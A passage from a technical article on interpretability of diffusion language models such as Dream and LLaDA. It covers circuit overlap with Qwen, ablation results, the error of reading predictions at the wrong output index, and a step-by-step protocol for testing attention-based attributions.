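An overlap of 0.193 means that about 324 of the 1,000 connections are the same, and 0.008 means about 16. Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training keeps the old circuits for tasks that depend on earlier text and largely discards them for the others. The depths support such a split, since the circuits for Countdown and gap-filling moved about 9 to 12 layers towards the input. The overlaps support it less well, because Dream kept more of Qwen's circuit for filling gaps than for working out who received the object.

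Ablations, which switch off parts of a model, confirmed that some of these connections matter. On the task about who received an object, removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other connections left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, switching off the most important components in layers 2 to 8 cut accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while a control that switched off random or late components left it at 89.4%. Replacing outputs with zeros creates internal states the model doesn't normally have, but the controls did that too.

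The number of denoising steps also differed, with one step for the task about who received an object and 12 or 13 for Countdown. Some of the shift towards early layers could come from averaging over steps in which most of the answer was still masked. Even so, layers that work for attribution in Qwen may not work in Dream.

### Reading the output at the right index

All of these tests are invalid if the tester reads the prediction from the wrong index. Dream predicts each token from the vector one position earlier, so its prediction for position 20 is at index 19, while LLaDA's is at index 20. Reading Dream's output at index 20 raises no error and gives plausible numbers, but they are for the token at position 21.

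Asadov and colleagues measured the effect of reading predictions at the wrong index on two versions of Dream-Coder 7B. One of their statistics checks whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another. For example, the probability of "New" times that of "York" after "New" should equal the probability of "York" times that of "New" before "York". The statistic measures, in bits, how much such products differ between the two orders. It was between 0.18 and 0.59 when the predictions were read at the correct index. At the wrong index it was between 6.9 and 8.3, which is 14 to 41 times as high and would suggest that Dream's predictions are barely consistent.

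Using the wrong index also removed or reversed a second result. With everything after the tested words masked, the models' confidence correlated with decoding errors at −0.66 and −0.69, as expected. At the wrong index, these correlations became +0.07 and +0.19. Only the estimate of total correlation revealed the mistake, because its median fell below −4 bits and true total correlation can't be negative.

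Asadov and colleagues run three checks on every model before using its output:

1. **Find the index.** Hide tokens whose identity is known and compare the log-probabilities of the right tokens at the index before, at and after each position. The same index should win with one hidden token and with four, by at least one bit. In their models it won by 6.9 to 11.0 bits.
2. **Repeat the pass.** Run the same input twice and require identical outputs, then check that grouping inputs into different batches doesn't change the top predictions.
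3. **Generate some text.** Fill a fully masked sequence and read it. At a wrong index, one token filled 21 to 32 of 32 positions. At the right one, no token appeared more than three times in a row.

The second check can't detect a wrong index, but it rules out numerical faults that could obscure the results of the other two. The shift affects interventions as well as measurements. To block the attention behind Dream's prediction for position 20, a tester has to block attention from query position 19. The positions of the source tokens don't shift.

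### A protocol for one attribution

Suppose someone wants to test an attention-based explanation of why LLaDA completed "Maria grew up in Porto and works in Lyon. Her home town is [MASK]" with "Porto". The test could go as follows:

1. **Fix the question.** Choose the denoising step just before the decoder committed the token, with the logit of "Porto" minus the logit of "Lyon" as the score. Keep all other text as it was at that step, and confirm the output index.
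2. **Measure influence.** Replace each source word with several others of the same kind, such as "Braga" and "Faro" for "Porto", and once with [MASK]. Record the change in the score each time.
3. **Add baselines.** Rank the same words by their distance from the masked position, and also at random. An attribution that does no better than distance has told the user nothing about this text.
4. **Estimate the noise.** Compare the effects of different replacements for the same words, as Jin and colleagues did when they tested RIFT.
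5. **Correlate within each prompt.** Repeat the procedure on many prompts, compute one rank correlation for each, and report their average and spread.
6. **Follow up the top words.** Block the answer position's reads from them to see whether attention carried the influence directly, and generate new answers to see whether the words also worked through earlier choices.

The noise in step 4 limits how well any attribution can do. If two sets of replacement effects have a correlation of r, and their errors are independent and of equal size, the highest correlation that a perfect score can be expected to reach with their average is

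$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

For r = 0.6, the limit is 0.87, so noise alone would not explain why an attribution's correlation is only 0.6. For r = 0.2, the limit is 0.58, and more replacements are needed before the comparison is informative.

Step 5 matters because pooling words from different prompts can hide that attention ranks the words incorrectly within each prompt. Suppose two words in one prompt have attention scores of 0.1 and 0.2 and effects of 0.02 and 0.01, and two words in another prompt have scores of 0.6 and 0.7 and effects of 0.50 and 0.40. The rank correlation between attention and effect is −1 within each prompt. Pooling the four words gives a rank correlation of +0.6, only because both scores and effects are larger in the second prompt. The highest correlations in the reveal test for ADAS also came from pooling pairs from many texts.
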